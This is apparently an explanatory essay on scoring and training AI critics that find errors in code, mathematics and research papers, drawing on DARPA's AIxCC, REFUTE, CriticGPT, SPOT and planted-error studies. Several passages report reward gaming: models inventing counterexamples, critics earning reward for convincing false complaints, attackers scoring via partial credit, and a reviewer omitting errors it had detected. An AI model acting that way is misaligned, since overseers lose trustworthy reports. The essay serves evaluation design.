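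Instructions and penalties mostly trade precision against recall, as the aggressive prompt did for most models in Ho and colleagues' study of research proposals. OpenAI improved both by letting GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change, and dedicated training helped further. In another test, the reviewer found a large share of known severe bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, and extra computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. The test contained only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it can't show whether the reviewer's new findings were right. Still, a designer who wants fewer false alarms might try giving the critic more evidence before raising the penalty.

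### The AI Cyber Challenge's accuracy multiplier

The US defence research agency DARPA used a different kind of penalty in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest between autonomous systems that find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a wrong submission has no fixed price. Instead, the organisers multiply a team's points on each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

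AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions on that challenge divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. The main submissions are patches and proofs of vulnerability. A proof is an input that reliably crashes the program. It earns 2 points at the start of a challenge, and this falls steadily to 1 point at the deadline. A patch earns three times as much.

If only proofs count, each at full value, a team with five right and none wrong has 10 points. Submitting a wrong one lowers r to 5/6 and AM to 0.9992, and the team loses less than 0.01 of a point. A team with five right and five wrong has an AM of 0.9375 and a score of 9.375. Another wrong proof would lower its score by 0.26 and another right one would raise it by 2.11, so the threshold c/(b + c) is about 11%.

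| Wrong proofs so far (with five right) | Cost of one more wrong proof | A guess pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.059 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 0.131 | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0.260 | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.206 | 9.2% |

With five right, the threshold peaks at about 11.4% and then declines, so a guess with a one-in-eight chance of being right is always worth making. But flooding lowers the score. If the team with a perfect 10 adds twenty guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, its average score falls to about 8.1.

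This roughly matches what the organisers wanted. DARPA states that the multiplier should encourage accuracy and cancel out any gain from inaccurate submissions, so that teams don't benefit from brute force. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include competitors and organisers, add in *SoK*, their study of the competition, that the fourth power allows for reasonable error rates to leave room for research.

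The rules on what counts as inaccurate are also worth copying. A proof that doesn't reproduce the crash counts against a team, but a second working proof of the same vulnerability is neutral. A patch that builds but fails the program's functional tests is also neutral, because developers normally revise patches after a failed test. A critic scheme could similarly give no reward for a duplicate of a valid objection without counting it as a false alarm.

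If a team has no points on a challenge, the multiplier has nothing to reduce, so it doesn't penalize wrong submissions unless the team scores there later. This problem would matter more for research papers. If a designer applied the same rule to each paper separately, critics could file any number of false alarms against sound papers without penalty. Calculating r over a large batch of papers would mostly solve this problem, and so would a fixed penalty.

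### How accurate the finalists were

Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced the results in August 2025. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave each team's overall share of accurate submissions, and Zhang and colleagues report the points that each lost to the multiplier:

| Team | Accurate submissions | Points lost | Final score |
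|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 91.3% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 89.3% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 44.4% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 53.8% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 94.8% | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 89.2% | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 42.9% | 1.1 | 9.6 |

DARPA credits the winner, Team Atlanta, with the highest rate of accurate submissions, but on Carney's figures Shellphish was more accurate.

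The penalty changed the order of only two teams. Adding up the points for each kind of submission gives Theori 227.0 before the penalty and Trail of Bits 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points and finished third, which paid $1.5 million instead of the $3 million for second place. Trail of Bits (2025) named its accuracy with patches as a likely reason for finishing second. Reliability also mattered, because both teams' systems stopped working partway through the final.

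The teams had prepared for the rule in different ways. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), Team Atlanta disabled its ability to submit patches without a proof of vulnerability to avoid accuracy penalties, while Theori built a mathematical model and allowed itself up to two speculative patches for every patch backed by a proof. Trail of Bits was a competitor and based this account on its reading of interviews, before the results were out. But Zhang and colleagues, who had all seven teams' code, also found that only Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse tried to make patches without proofs. These were the three least accurate teams.

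That doesn't prove that speculation caused the errors. Only 31.7% of Theori's patches and 23.3% of Fuzzing Brain's were accurate, and the invalid ones came in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is how the systems were built, for example generating patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Since the multiplier applies to each challenge separately, a burst of bad patches on one challenge doesn't reduce the points from the others. Theori lost only about 7% of its points, even though most of its submissions were wrong.

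## Requiring a counterexample or a failing test

A penalty for false alarms makes critics more careful, but somebody still has to work out which objections are false. For some claims, the critic can do most of that work by supplying a case in which the claim fails. The proofs of vulnerability in DARPA's contest worked this way, since the organisers only had to run the program on the supplied input and see whether it crashed.

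### What counts as a counterexample

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, split a claim into a set of conditions H and a conclusion P. The claim is true if every input x that meets the conditions also makes the conclusion true:

for every x, H(x) ⇒ P(x)

A counterexample is an input x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false.

Suppose a function is documented to return the largest sum of one or more consecutive entries in any non-empty list of numbers. On the list [−3, −1] it returns 0, perhaps because the programmer initialized the "best sum so far" to 0. The only possible runs are [−3], [−1] and [−3, −1], which add up to −3, −1 and −4, so the right answer is −1. This one list refutes the claim that the function works as documented, however many other lists it handles correctly.

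An empty list isn't a valid counterexample, even if the function crashes on it, because the documentation doesn't specify what the function does with empty lists. If the documentation allowed a run of no entries, which adds up to 0, instead of requiring "one or more", the function would be right about [−3, −1] and the objection would be wrong.

A single counterexample can refute a claim only if the claim covers every case. If the claim is that method A beats a baseline on average, one test item that A gets wrong does not refute it, and the critic has to recompute the average.

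### REFUTE, a benchmark from early 2025

Sinha and colleagues built REFUTE from incorrect programs on Codeforces, a site for programming contests where contestants can "hack" a rival's program by finding an input that breaks it. They started with 647 problems from 2024 and January 2025, then dropped the easiest problems and those that allow several correct outputs or need an interactive grader. For each remaining problem, they chose one program that gave wrong answers, preferring programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before a human hacked them. They then removed 58 programs that random inputs could break within a minute and 21 that contained a deliberate bug to bait hackers, which left 324 programs.

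The model reads the problem and the wrong program, then writes a script that prints an input. A validator checks that the input obeys the problem's constraints. The benchmark then runs the wrong program and the official solution on that input. The model succeeds if the outputs differ, so nobody has to judge whether its explanation is convincing.

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, found counterexamples for 8.9% of the programs. The team estimated from its contest rating that it could solve 48.7% of the problems from scratch. Showing o3-mini the correct solution raised its success rate from 8.6% to 9.3%, so not knowing the right answer was only a small part of the difficulty.

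The team also asked models to write a slow, simple solution and try random inputs until its output differed from the wrong program's. On average, 35% of the samples ended with an invalid counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the model's own solution was wrong. A research critic that recomputes a paper's result could likewise report its own bug as the author's.

### What 2026 models achieve

*Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* still cited the REFUTE figure in June 2026, but the figure describes how models from early 2025 performed on programs that the REFUTE team chose because they were hard to break.

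The closest recent evidence is from mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa et al., 2026) removes one condition from each of a set of undergraduate theorems, which often makes the theorem false. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short Python checker for each new conjecture. The checker tests whether a proposed counterexample meets each remaining condition and whether the conclusion fails. One author reviewed 177 of the checkers' decisions and agreed with 97.7% of them.

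Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families found valid counterexamples for 42% to 58% of 201 test conjectures on the first attempt. That is far better than 9%, but the tasks are different and these may well be easier, since the test set contains only conjectures for which Gemini 3.1 Pro had already found a counterexample that passed the checker.

Zouak and colleagues also found that training on counterexamples can teach a model to invent them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate worked counterexamples to false conjectures. Before this training, it recognised 27% of 347 true theorems as true. Afterwards it recognised none, and made up counterexamples to true theorems. The collapse occurred in all four training runs and in a second model. When the team asked only whether each theorem was true or false, the score fell less, from 36% to 21%.

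The team then continued the training with a reward, comparing two versions:

| Training | Valid counterexamples to false conjectures | True theorems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% |
| Imitation only | 35% | 0% |
| Imitation, then reward with partial credit | 50% | 34% |
| Imitation, then reward for the outcome only | 50% | 65% |

A developer who tested these critics only on false claims would have rated the last two equally. Zouak and colleagues blame the partial credit, which the model earned for meeting a conjecture's conditions even when the conclusion still held. Unlike the outcome-only reward, the partial-credit reward also deducted 0.3 when the model said it had no counterexample, which may have contributed.

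The outcome-only reward was also flawed, because it rewarded any answer that made the conclusion false, even one that violated the conditions. For 9% of the test conjectures, the resulting model gave such an answer, like the empty list. A designer should reward an answer only when it satisfies the conditions and makes the conclusion false. *Solvita* (2026), a system for competitive programming, gives its attacking agent some credit for the share of its inputs that are valid, so the agent can score points with inputs that expose no failure.

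### Disproofs in a formal language

A critic can also prove that its counterexample works by writing the proof in Lean, a formal language in which software checks every step. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to propose counterexamples and another to write the Lean proofs. They made about 575,000 training problems by removing conditions from provable theorems.

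On 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, the counterexample proposer and the proof writer together solved 222 (21%) at the first attempt. The best existing system solved 127. Most of the improvement came from better proof writing. Training only the proposer raised the success rate from 14.1% to 15.2%, while training only the proof writer raised it to 19.1%. A scheme that demands formal proofs may therefore reject critics that have found a valid counterexample but can't write the proof.

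Lean checks a proof against the statement as written, so it can't detect that the statement itself is wrong. Li and colleagues had to correct such a mistake in their own paper. The original theorem covers integer sequences that follow a fixed rule, with x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211 and x(12) = 375. It says that if x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523. Dropping the condition on x(13) gives the conjecture that x(14) is never 523, so a counterexample must have x(14) = 523. But the statement in the earlier draft required a sequence in which x(14) is *not* 523. A model supplied one with x(14) = 0, and they labelled it correct even though it agrees with the conjecture. The corrected version gives a sequence with x(13) = 420 and x(14) = 523, which refutes the conjecture.

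Another easy mistake is to ask for an x such that "if x meets the conditions, the conclusion fails". Any x that breaks the conditions satisfies that statement, so Lean would accept a critic's proof even though x is not a counterexample. The target has to require that x meets the conditions *and* the conclusion fails.

Models are much worse at formally specifying what a program should do than at writing the program. In *VeriContest* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of programming problems but a correct formal specification for only 57.16%. Translation into formal language can also remove the error that the critic wants to expose. When *FaithformBench* (2026) tested models on translating flawed mathematics, general-purpose frontier models preserved the flaws better than specialised translators did. Before rewarding a formal disproof, the adjudicator should compare the formal statement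 with the original sentence in the paper.

### When the failing test is wrong

In software, a counterexample is usually a failing test, which consists of an input and an expected result. The input can be legitimate even if the expected result is wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix for each issue without seeing the tests used to check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Those faulty problems make up at least 16% of the full benchmark. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty.

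In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests for the code-checking tool pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. If a critic filed either set of tests against a correct fix, an adjudicator who only ran them would uphold a false alarm.

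OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a human reviewer judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%. An author who answers an objection by pointing to passing tests may therefore still be wrong.

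The system in *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) guards against bad tests by counting an attack on a program as successful only if the input obeys the problem's constraints, a known correct solution handles it properly, and the target program fails on it. Running the correct solution produces the expected output, so the language model doesn't have to supply it.

The system also tests its own tools before it attacks anything. It gives the validator illegal inputs that should fail and unusual legal ones that should pass. It gives the checker, which judges outputs, wrong answers that look right and right answers that look odd. It then repairs whichever tool made a mistake, and human experts step in for fewer than 5% of cases. Expert programmers inspected a random sample of 600 finished attacks and found that all were valid. This shows that the attacks are precise, but it doesn't measure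 how many bugs they miss.

Research claims rarely come with a known correct solution, and *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates the danger of using a model's own answer instead. The method turns a model's reasoning about a question into a program, alters the question, and compares the program's result with the model's new answer. The model answered only 28.6% of the altered questions correctly. As a result, the comparison supported correct reasoning just 54.5% of the time, and wrong reasoning 16.4% of the time. Agreement was useful evidence, but disagreement often meant only that the model had answered the altered question incorrectly. The method therefore promotes an answer when the two results agree, but never demotes one because they disagree.

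A critic that files a failing test should therefore quote the words in the claim that imply the expected result. Where it can, it should also justify that result without relying on another program, for example by listing the three possible runs of [−3, −1]. It should also record the software versions, because some tests in the original SWE-bench passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version.

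### A script for the leaked test items

For the invented paper about method A, runnable evidence would be a script that lists the leaked items and recomputes both scores without them. The core of it is short:

```python
seen = {clean(text) for text in training_texts}
leaked = [i for i in items if clean(i.text) in seen]
rest = [i for i in items if clean(i.text) not in seen]

for i in leaked:
    print(i.id, i.text)

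for group in (items, leaked, rest):
    print(len(group),
          mean(i.a_correct for i in group),
          mean(i.baseline_correct for i in group))
```

Here `clean` removes differences in spacing and capital letters, and the two `correct` fields are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that the script gives these results:

| Items | A | Baseline | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
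| All 10,000 | 71.0% | 68.0% | 3.0 points |
| The 400 leaked items | 100.0% | 70.0% | 30.0 points |
| The other 9,600 | 69.8% | 67.9% | 1.9 points |

The top row checks the script. If it didn't match the paper's published scores, the critic would probably be using different data or a different scoring rule, and nobody should trust the other rows. The adjudicator can also copy a training passage into the test file to see whether the script finds it, and add a newly written passage to see whether the script wrongly reports a match.

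The adjudicator should also check the matching rule by reading a sample of the matches, because an exact match misses reworded items and a looser rule may flag items that share only a stock phrase. The script can then show that the items leaked and compute the scores without them, but someone still has to judge whether a lead of 1.9 points is enough to support the paper's claim.

The critic can run this script only if the authors have released the training data and the result for each item. If the training data is private, the critic can use a weaker test and check whether A has memorized test items. OpenAI prompted models to recall problems in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced exact details of one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. A critic could give A the first half of a test item and save the output if A completes it word for word. That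 would be good evidence that A had seen the item, but it wouldn't show how many items leaked. The designer could also ask the authors to run the critic's script on their private data and publish the output, although this relies on their honesty.

Whether a critic must run a test before filing should depend on what it can access and how much computing the test takes. Take the earlier prediction that A would lead by less than one point on legal test set L. If A and L are public and the test costs a few dollars to run, the critic should run it first. If the test needs a private model or weeks of computing, the designer could let the critic file the prediction untested and withhold the reward until someone runs the test.

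### What no script can show

Many serious research errors can occur even when every calculation is correct. A script can reproduce every score and still not reveal whether model A leads because of its training method or its larger size. A size-matched run would settle this, but the critic may not have the means to do one. A script alone also can't show that a test of "reasoning" mostly measures memory, that workers lied in a survey their employer conducted, or that a historian took a thesis from a source without questioning it. If authors ran twenty experiments and reported only the best one, the evidence is in files that the critic doesn't have.

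Even in mathematics, a valid disproof need not include a specific counterexample. In 1958, Brian Haselgrove disproved George Pólya's conjecture about prime factors without identifying a number that violates it. A reward scheme that required a specific counterexample would have given his proof no credit.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many scientific hypotheses are hard to put in a form that code can check. They suggest building tests in which models propose counterexamples to claims in ordinary language, but someone would then have to judge the answers, which running code makes unnecessary.

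Rewarding only objections that come with a runnable test would also leave many correct suspicions unrewarded. Every program in REFUTE is wrong, so a critic that called them all wrong would have been right every time, but o3-mini could have backed that verdict with an input that makes the program fail for only about 9% of them. Operators would stop paying for searches that rarely earn a reward, as they would under a high penalty.

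A better rule is to give a bonus for runnable evidence without requiring it for every objection. OpenAI's formula for its code reviewer counts the time people spend checking a comment against that comment. If an adjudicator needs an hour to check an objection by hand and ten minutes with a script, the designer can add a bonus worth up to the fifty minutes saved. Objections about missing controls or doubtful assumptions would still earn the ordinary reward when an adjudicator upholds them. The designer should require a script only when code can show the alleged fact and the critic has the data to show it, as with the leaked items. The bonus should also depend on the objection being upheld, since otherwise critics would attach scripts that run but prove nothing about the claim.

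## Training and testing critics on planted errors

When no script can test a claim, a developer can still get ground truth by planting an error and recording what it is. Anyone can then check whether a critic reported that error. For worked solutions in mathematics, people can label each step instead. Planted errors can also be used for training, as OpenAI did in 2024 with CriticGPT, which preceded its code reviewer.

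### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. As ChatGPT improved, its mistakes became harder for these people to notice. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained a GPT-4 model to point out bugs to them:

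1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote and inserts a subtle bug. In one example, a function that should return n separate empty lists returns the same list n times, so a change to one changes them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered program. If the critic finds the bug in all three of its attempts, the contractor is supposed to insert a trickier one.
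4. The same contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description. They rate whether each one includes the planted bug, misses anything serious, or contains a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it is overall.
5. The team trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts the overall rankings.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic to score higher with the reward model.

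The description gives raters something definite to look for. They agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a known bug to refer to. Without one, on ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code, they often disagreed.

McAleese and colleagues found that a critic trained only on unaltered programs performed far worse than one whose training included planted errors, though GPT-4 rather than people judged this comparison. They suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model.

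Even with planted bugs, CriticGPT's reward is still a prediction of human opinion. A contractor can easily confirm that a critique found the planted bug, but may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint about another line is correct. CriticGPT could therefore be rewarded for a false complaint that sounds convincing.

### A bonus for each highlighted issue

CriticGPT quotes a piece of code, called a highlight, before each comment. After training, the team added a search that generates 28 critiques of a program. It samples four openings, keeps the best two, samples four continuations of each, and repeats this until it has done four rounds. It then picks the critique with the highest value of:

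reward model score + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose critique A has two highlights and a reward model score of 1.0, while critique B has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, A wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, B wins by 1.9 to 1.6. B's three extra highlights may include a real bug that A missed, but its lower score suggests that some of them are nitpicks or invented problems.

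The modifier adds a bonus for each objection, so an extra objection is worth including if it lowers the reward model score by less than the bonus. The team tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five highlights per critique. Larger bonuses produced more comprehensive critiques with more spurious claims. A developer can change this setting without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for RLHF, because finding out would mean repeating the whole data collection for each one.

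### Critics, people and teams

The human reviewers in the comparison reported a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time.

The advantage was smaller on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had caught:

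| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person | 62.8% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

CriticGPT's critiques contained nitpicks and invented bugs much more often than human critiques did, but less often than ChatGPT's. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) cites this improvement over ChatGPT as one reason raters preferred CriticGPT.

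In the human-machine teams, contractors edited a critique that CriticGPT had already written, deleting comments more often than they added them. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone but had fewer spurious claims, so the contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing those claims. They did this imperfectly, since OpenAI also reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

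The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique found an issue that substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second rater gave answers that the first had called flawless a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, so the fourfold difference doesn't measure how much the critic improved people's ability to find errors.

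Critiques made no significant difference to how well people judged hard competition programs. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a model's critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics had too little computation, because the team had sampled many solutions to get each pair but only one critique per solution. The experiment shows that finding more planted bugs needn't help people reach the right verdict on difficult work, though it used an early critic without the search and so doesn't show what a current critic could do.

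### How planted errors differ from natural ones

In OpenAI's data, the natural bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to find. This is partly a selection effect, since the only natural bugs included were ones someone had already caught.

Before the team added the search, this difference led CriticGPT to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic trained only on altered numbers may likewise learn to ignore missing controls.

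Errors planted in research papers are often too easy to find. Litvak discarded his first set because the models found nearly all of them, and to make good ones he had to delete text as well as change it. To imitate the leak in the invented paper about method A, a designer could take a sound paper and delete the sentence in which the authors say they removed test items from the training data. The correct objection would then be that the paper's claim is unsupported, and the answer key should record that objection.

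Another approach is to generate many errors and throw out the easy ones. For its papers outside machine learning, *FLAWS* (2025) kept only 7% of the errors that GPT-5 inserted and 32% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A critic's recall on the hard planted errors that remain probably understates its recall on a more ordinary mix.

The wording can also reveal that an error was planted. Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of their planted contradictions. The readers found that 34% fit poorly with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. The team's best system caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims. On papers withdrawn by their authors because of real errors, it found 26% under a lenient grading rule and 16% under a strict one. Artificial wording probably explains only part of this drop, because the system was designed for machine-learning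 papers and the withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics.

High recall on planted errors can also come from choosing errors that a tool is built to find. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) reports that a checking tool caught 67 of 68 planted fake citations and broken cross-references. When the developers ran the full tool on real papers and had Claude Sonnet judge 379 of its findings, Sonnet rated 14% true and 60% false. Most of the false ones came from database searches for references, which the planted errors hadn't tested.

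### Training on each kind of error

Language models sometimes copy the wrong cell from a table or skip a row. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two critics, both based on the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to detect such mistakes.

The team trained one critic on natural errors. They collected a larger model's answers to a set of table questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled the segments where the model misread the table. They trained the other critic on errors that a program had inserted using four fixed rules. They then tested both critics on 3,600 segments written by three models on three datasets, and half of these segments contained natural errors.

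The critic trained on natural errors averaged an F1 of 78.2%, compared with 69.5% for the untrained model, and improved on every combination of model and dataset. The critic trained on planted errors improved mainly on answers from the same model or dataset as its training data. Its performance declined on financial tables and on answers from a different kind of model. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had learned quirks of the planted errors.

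The comparison may somewhat favour the critic trained on natural errors. Sonnet 3.7 labelled both that critic's training data and the test data, so the critic may have learned some of Sonnet's labelling tendencies. For the test data, Sonnet also had access to the correct answers.

CriticGPT's training transferred better, since the model beat ChatGPT on natural bugs after learning mostly from planted ones. People trying to outwit a critic wrote its planted bugs, which were probably more varied than errors generated by four rules. The two studies also used different tasks, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered. A developer who trains a critic on rule-made errors because they are easy to produce should test it on natural ones before deploying it.

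### SPOT and later results

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built SPOT, a benchmark of errors that papers' authors had admitted. They started with withdrawn preprints and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. They kept recent papers in which the admitted error was visible in the paper itself. This left 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The most common errors were faulty equations or proofs (37) and duplicated figures (27).

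OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 10.1% recall and 3.1% precision. Running o3 four times instead of once raised its chance of finding an error from 18.4% to 37.8%, but each run adds flags that somebody has to check.

SPOT counts every flag as false unless it matches an error on the list. That could penalise a critic for finding a real error that isn't listed, so experts checked the flags from o3 and Gemini on a few of the papers. They found one such error, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. The low precision therefore seems to come mostly from flags that really were false, though the check was small.

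Measured precision changes a lot when people judge each flag on its merits. In *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed 263 of the AI checker's 316 flags as mistakes, a precision of 83.2%, but rated only 86 of those mistakes as substantive. If flags for minor mistakes count as spurious, precision falls to about 27%. The same checker found 60% of the 90 planted mistakes.

By June 2026, newer models did much better on part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's tool on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%). Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, the tool constructed a counterexample to a false claim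 that the single call had accepted.

These results aren't comparable with o3's 21.1%, which covers every kind of error, including duplicated figures. The new grader also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. In 2025, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs within four runs.

Jayaram and colleagues don't report precision for this test, but they surveyed authors who had used an earlier version of the tool before submitting to two conferences. At one conference 56% of respondents called its feedback mostly or entirely factual, as did 65% at the other. Designers who reuse withdrawn papers should also turn off web search, as Teo and colleagues did, because a public retraction notice can reveal the answer.

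### Planting errors in live work

An organisation that runs critics all year can test them without waiting for retractions by mixing papers with planted errors into the ordinary queue. It can also add clean controls, which are carefully checked papers with no planted error. An adjudicator still has to read every flag on a clean control, because a careful check can miss real mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues' judges could likewise confirm that a flag on a clean copy was a genuine problem.

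*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a workable method for planting errors. A program finds passages where an error could go, and a model alters some of them and explains what is now wrong. The edits that pass validation and verification go into the paper. The designer should have a person confirm that each edit damages a claim, and should record the error on the same form critics use for objections. It's simplest to plant one error per paper, so that one can't distract the critic from another.

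Planted errors should also be fairly rare, or a critic in training may learn to object too readily.

Critics mustn't be able to recognise the test papers, since an operator who could do so might search hard only in those. The designer can take several precautions:

- **Edit the controls too.** The same tool that plants errors should reword a sentence in each clean control without changing its meaning. Signs of editing then no longer indicate an error.
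- **Try to detect the edits.** OpenAI trained classifiers to distinguish altered programs from good ones, and small models struggled. But a classifier can also succeed by noticing the bug itself. A better test is whether a classifier can tell harmlessly edited papers from untouched ones. If it can, the editing leaves a trace.
- **Hide the originals.** As Teo and colleagues point out, a critic with web access could find the original paper and compare the two. Unpublished drafts avoid this problem if their authors consent.
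- **Replace the errors.** A planted error that a developer has used for training is no longer a fair test. Using several people and models to write new ones also makes a single style harder to learn.

The designer should reward critics equally for finding planted and natural errors, and withdraw the altered copies after scoring so that nobody cites them.

A critic may fail to report an error because it never detected it, or because it detected it but left it out. *ProReviewer* reports that a trained reviewer found 27% of the planted errors in 115 papers. Some of the errors it missed appeared in its working log but not in its final review. If a deployed critic often leaves out errors it has detected, lowering the penalty for false alarms may help more than having it search longer.

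Evaluations should report both the number of false alarms and the share of flags that are false, because one can fall while the other rises. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a longer prompt, its false flags on clean machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, so readers had fewer false alarms to deal with. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

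### An estimate with its margin of error

Suppose that over several months a critic finds 70 of 100 planted errors, each in a separate paper. Its estimated recall is 70%. The Wilson interval, which Teo and colleagues use for their small samples, gives a 95% range for a proportion p measured on n cases:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a critic finds 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 60% to 78%. If another critic finds 75 of 100, that isn't enough evidence to conclude that it's better.

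Suppose also that the critic raises a false alarm on 4 of 100 clean controls, a rate of 4% with a range of about 1.6% to 9.8%. This uncertainty matters a lot when flawed papers are rare. If 50 of 1,000 papers are flawed, a critic with 70% recall would flag 35 of them. It would also flag between 15 and 93 sound papers, so between 27% and 70% of the papers it flags would be flawed.

With 400 controls and 16 false alarms, that range narrows to between 37% and 60%. A designer who expects few flawed papers should therefore use many more clean controls than planted errors. If each paper contains several planted errors and results within a paper are correlated, the formula gives too narrow a range. Zubeldia and colleagues resample whole papers to account for this.

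The formula accounts for sampling error but not for the difference between planted and natural errors, which could easily be larger. To estimate that difference, the designer can record errors discovered later and check whether the critic had reported them. Corrected preprints are another source of natural errors, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test from mathematics papers whose authors later fixed a mistake. If a critic finds 70% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones, the designer should plan around the 30%, though that figure also excludes errors nobody has found.

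## Locating the first wrong step in mathematical solutions

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. Mathematics makes it possible to use those natural mistakes instead, because a model's solution divides into steps, and an expert can read them in order and mark the first wrong one. The position of that step gives a definite answer to check a critic against.

Researchers usually ask for the first wrong step because experts can often agree on where it is, but could disagree about whether the steps after it are correct. For example, if a solution calculates x = 2 when x is really 3, the next five steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong value.

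### Three critics on one short solution

Take an invented problem. In a class of 30 pupils, 18 play football, 15 play tennis and 7 play both. How many play neither? A model answers:

1. 18 − 7 = 11 pupils play only football.
2. 15 − 7 = 8 pupils play only tennis.
3. So 11 + 8 = 19 pupils play at least one sport.
4. So 30 − 19 = 11 pupils play neither.

Step 3 is wrong because it leaves out the seven who play both. A corrected version has 11 + 8 + 7 = 26 in step 3 and 30 − 26 = 4 in step 4. Suppose three critics each read both versions:

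| Critic | Flawed version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Step 3 omits the seven who play both." | "No error." |
| B | "Step 4 is wrong, because the answer is 4." | "No error." |
| C | "Step 3 miscounts the seven who play both." | "Step 3 miscounts the seven who play both." |

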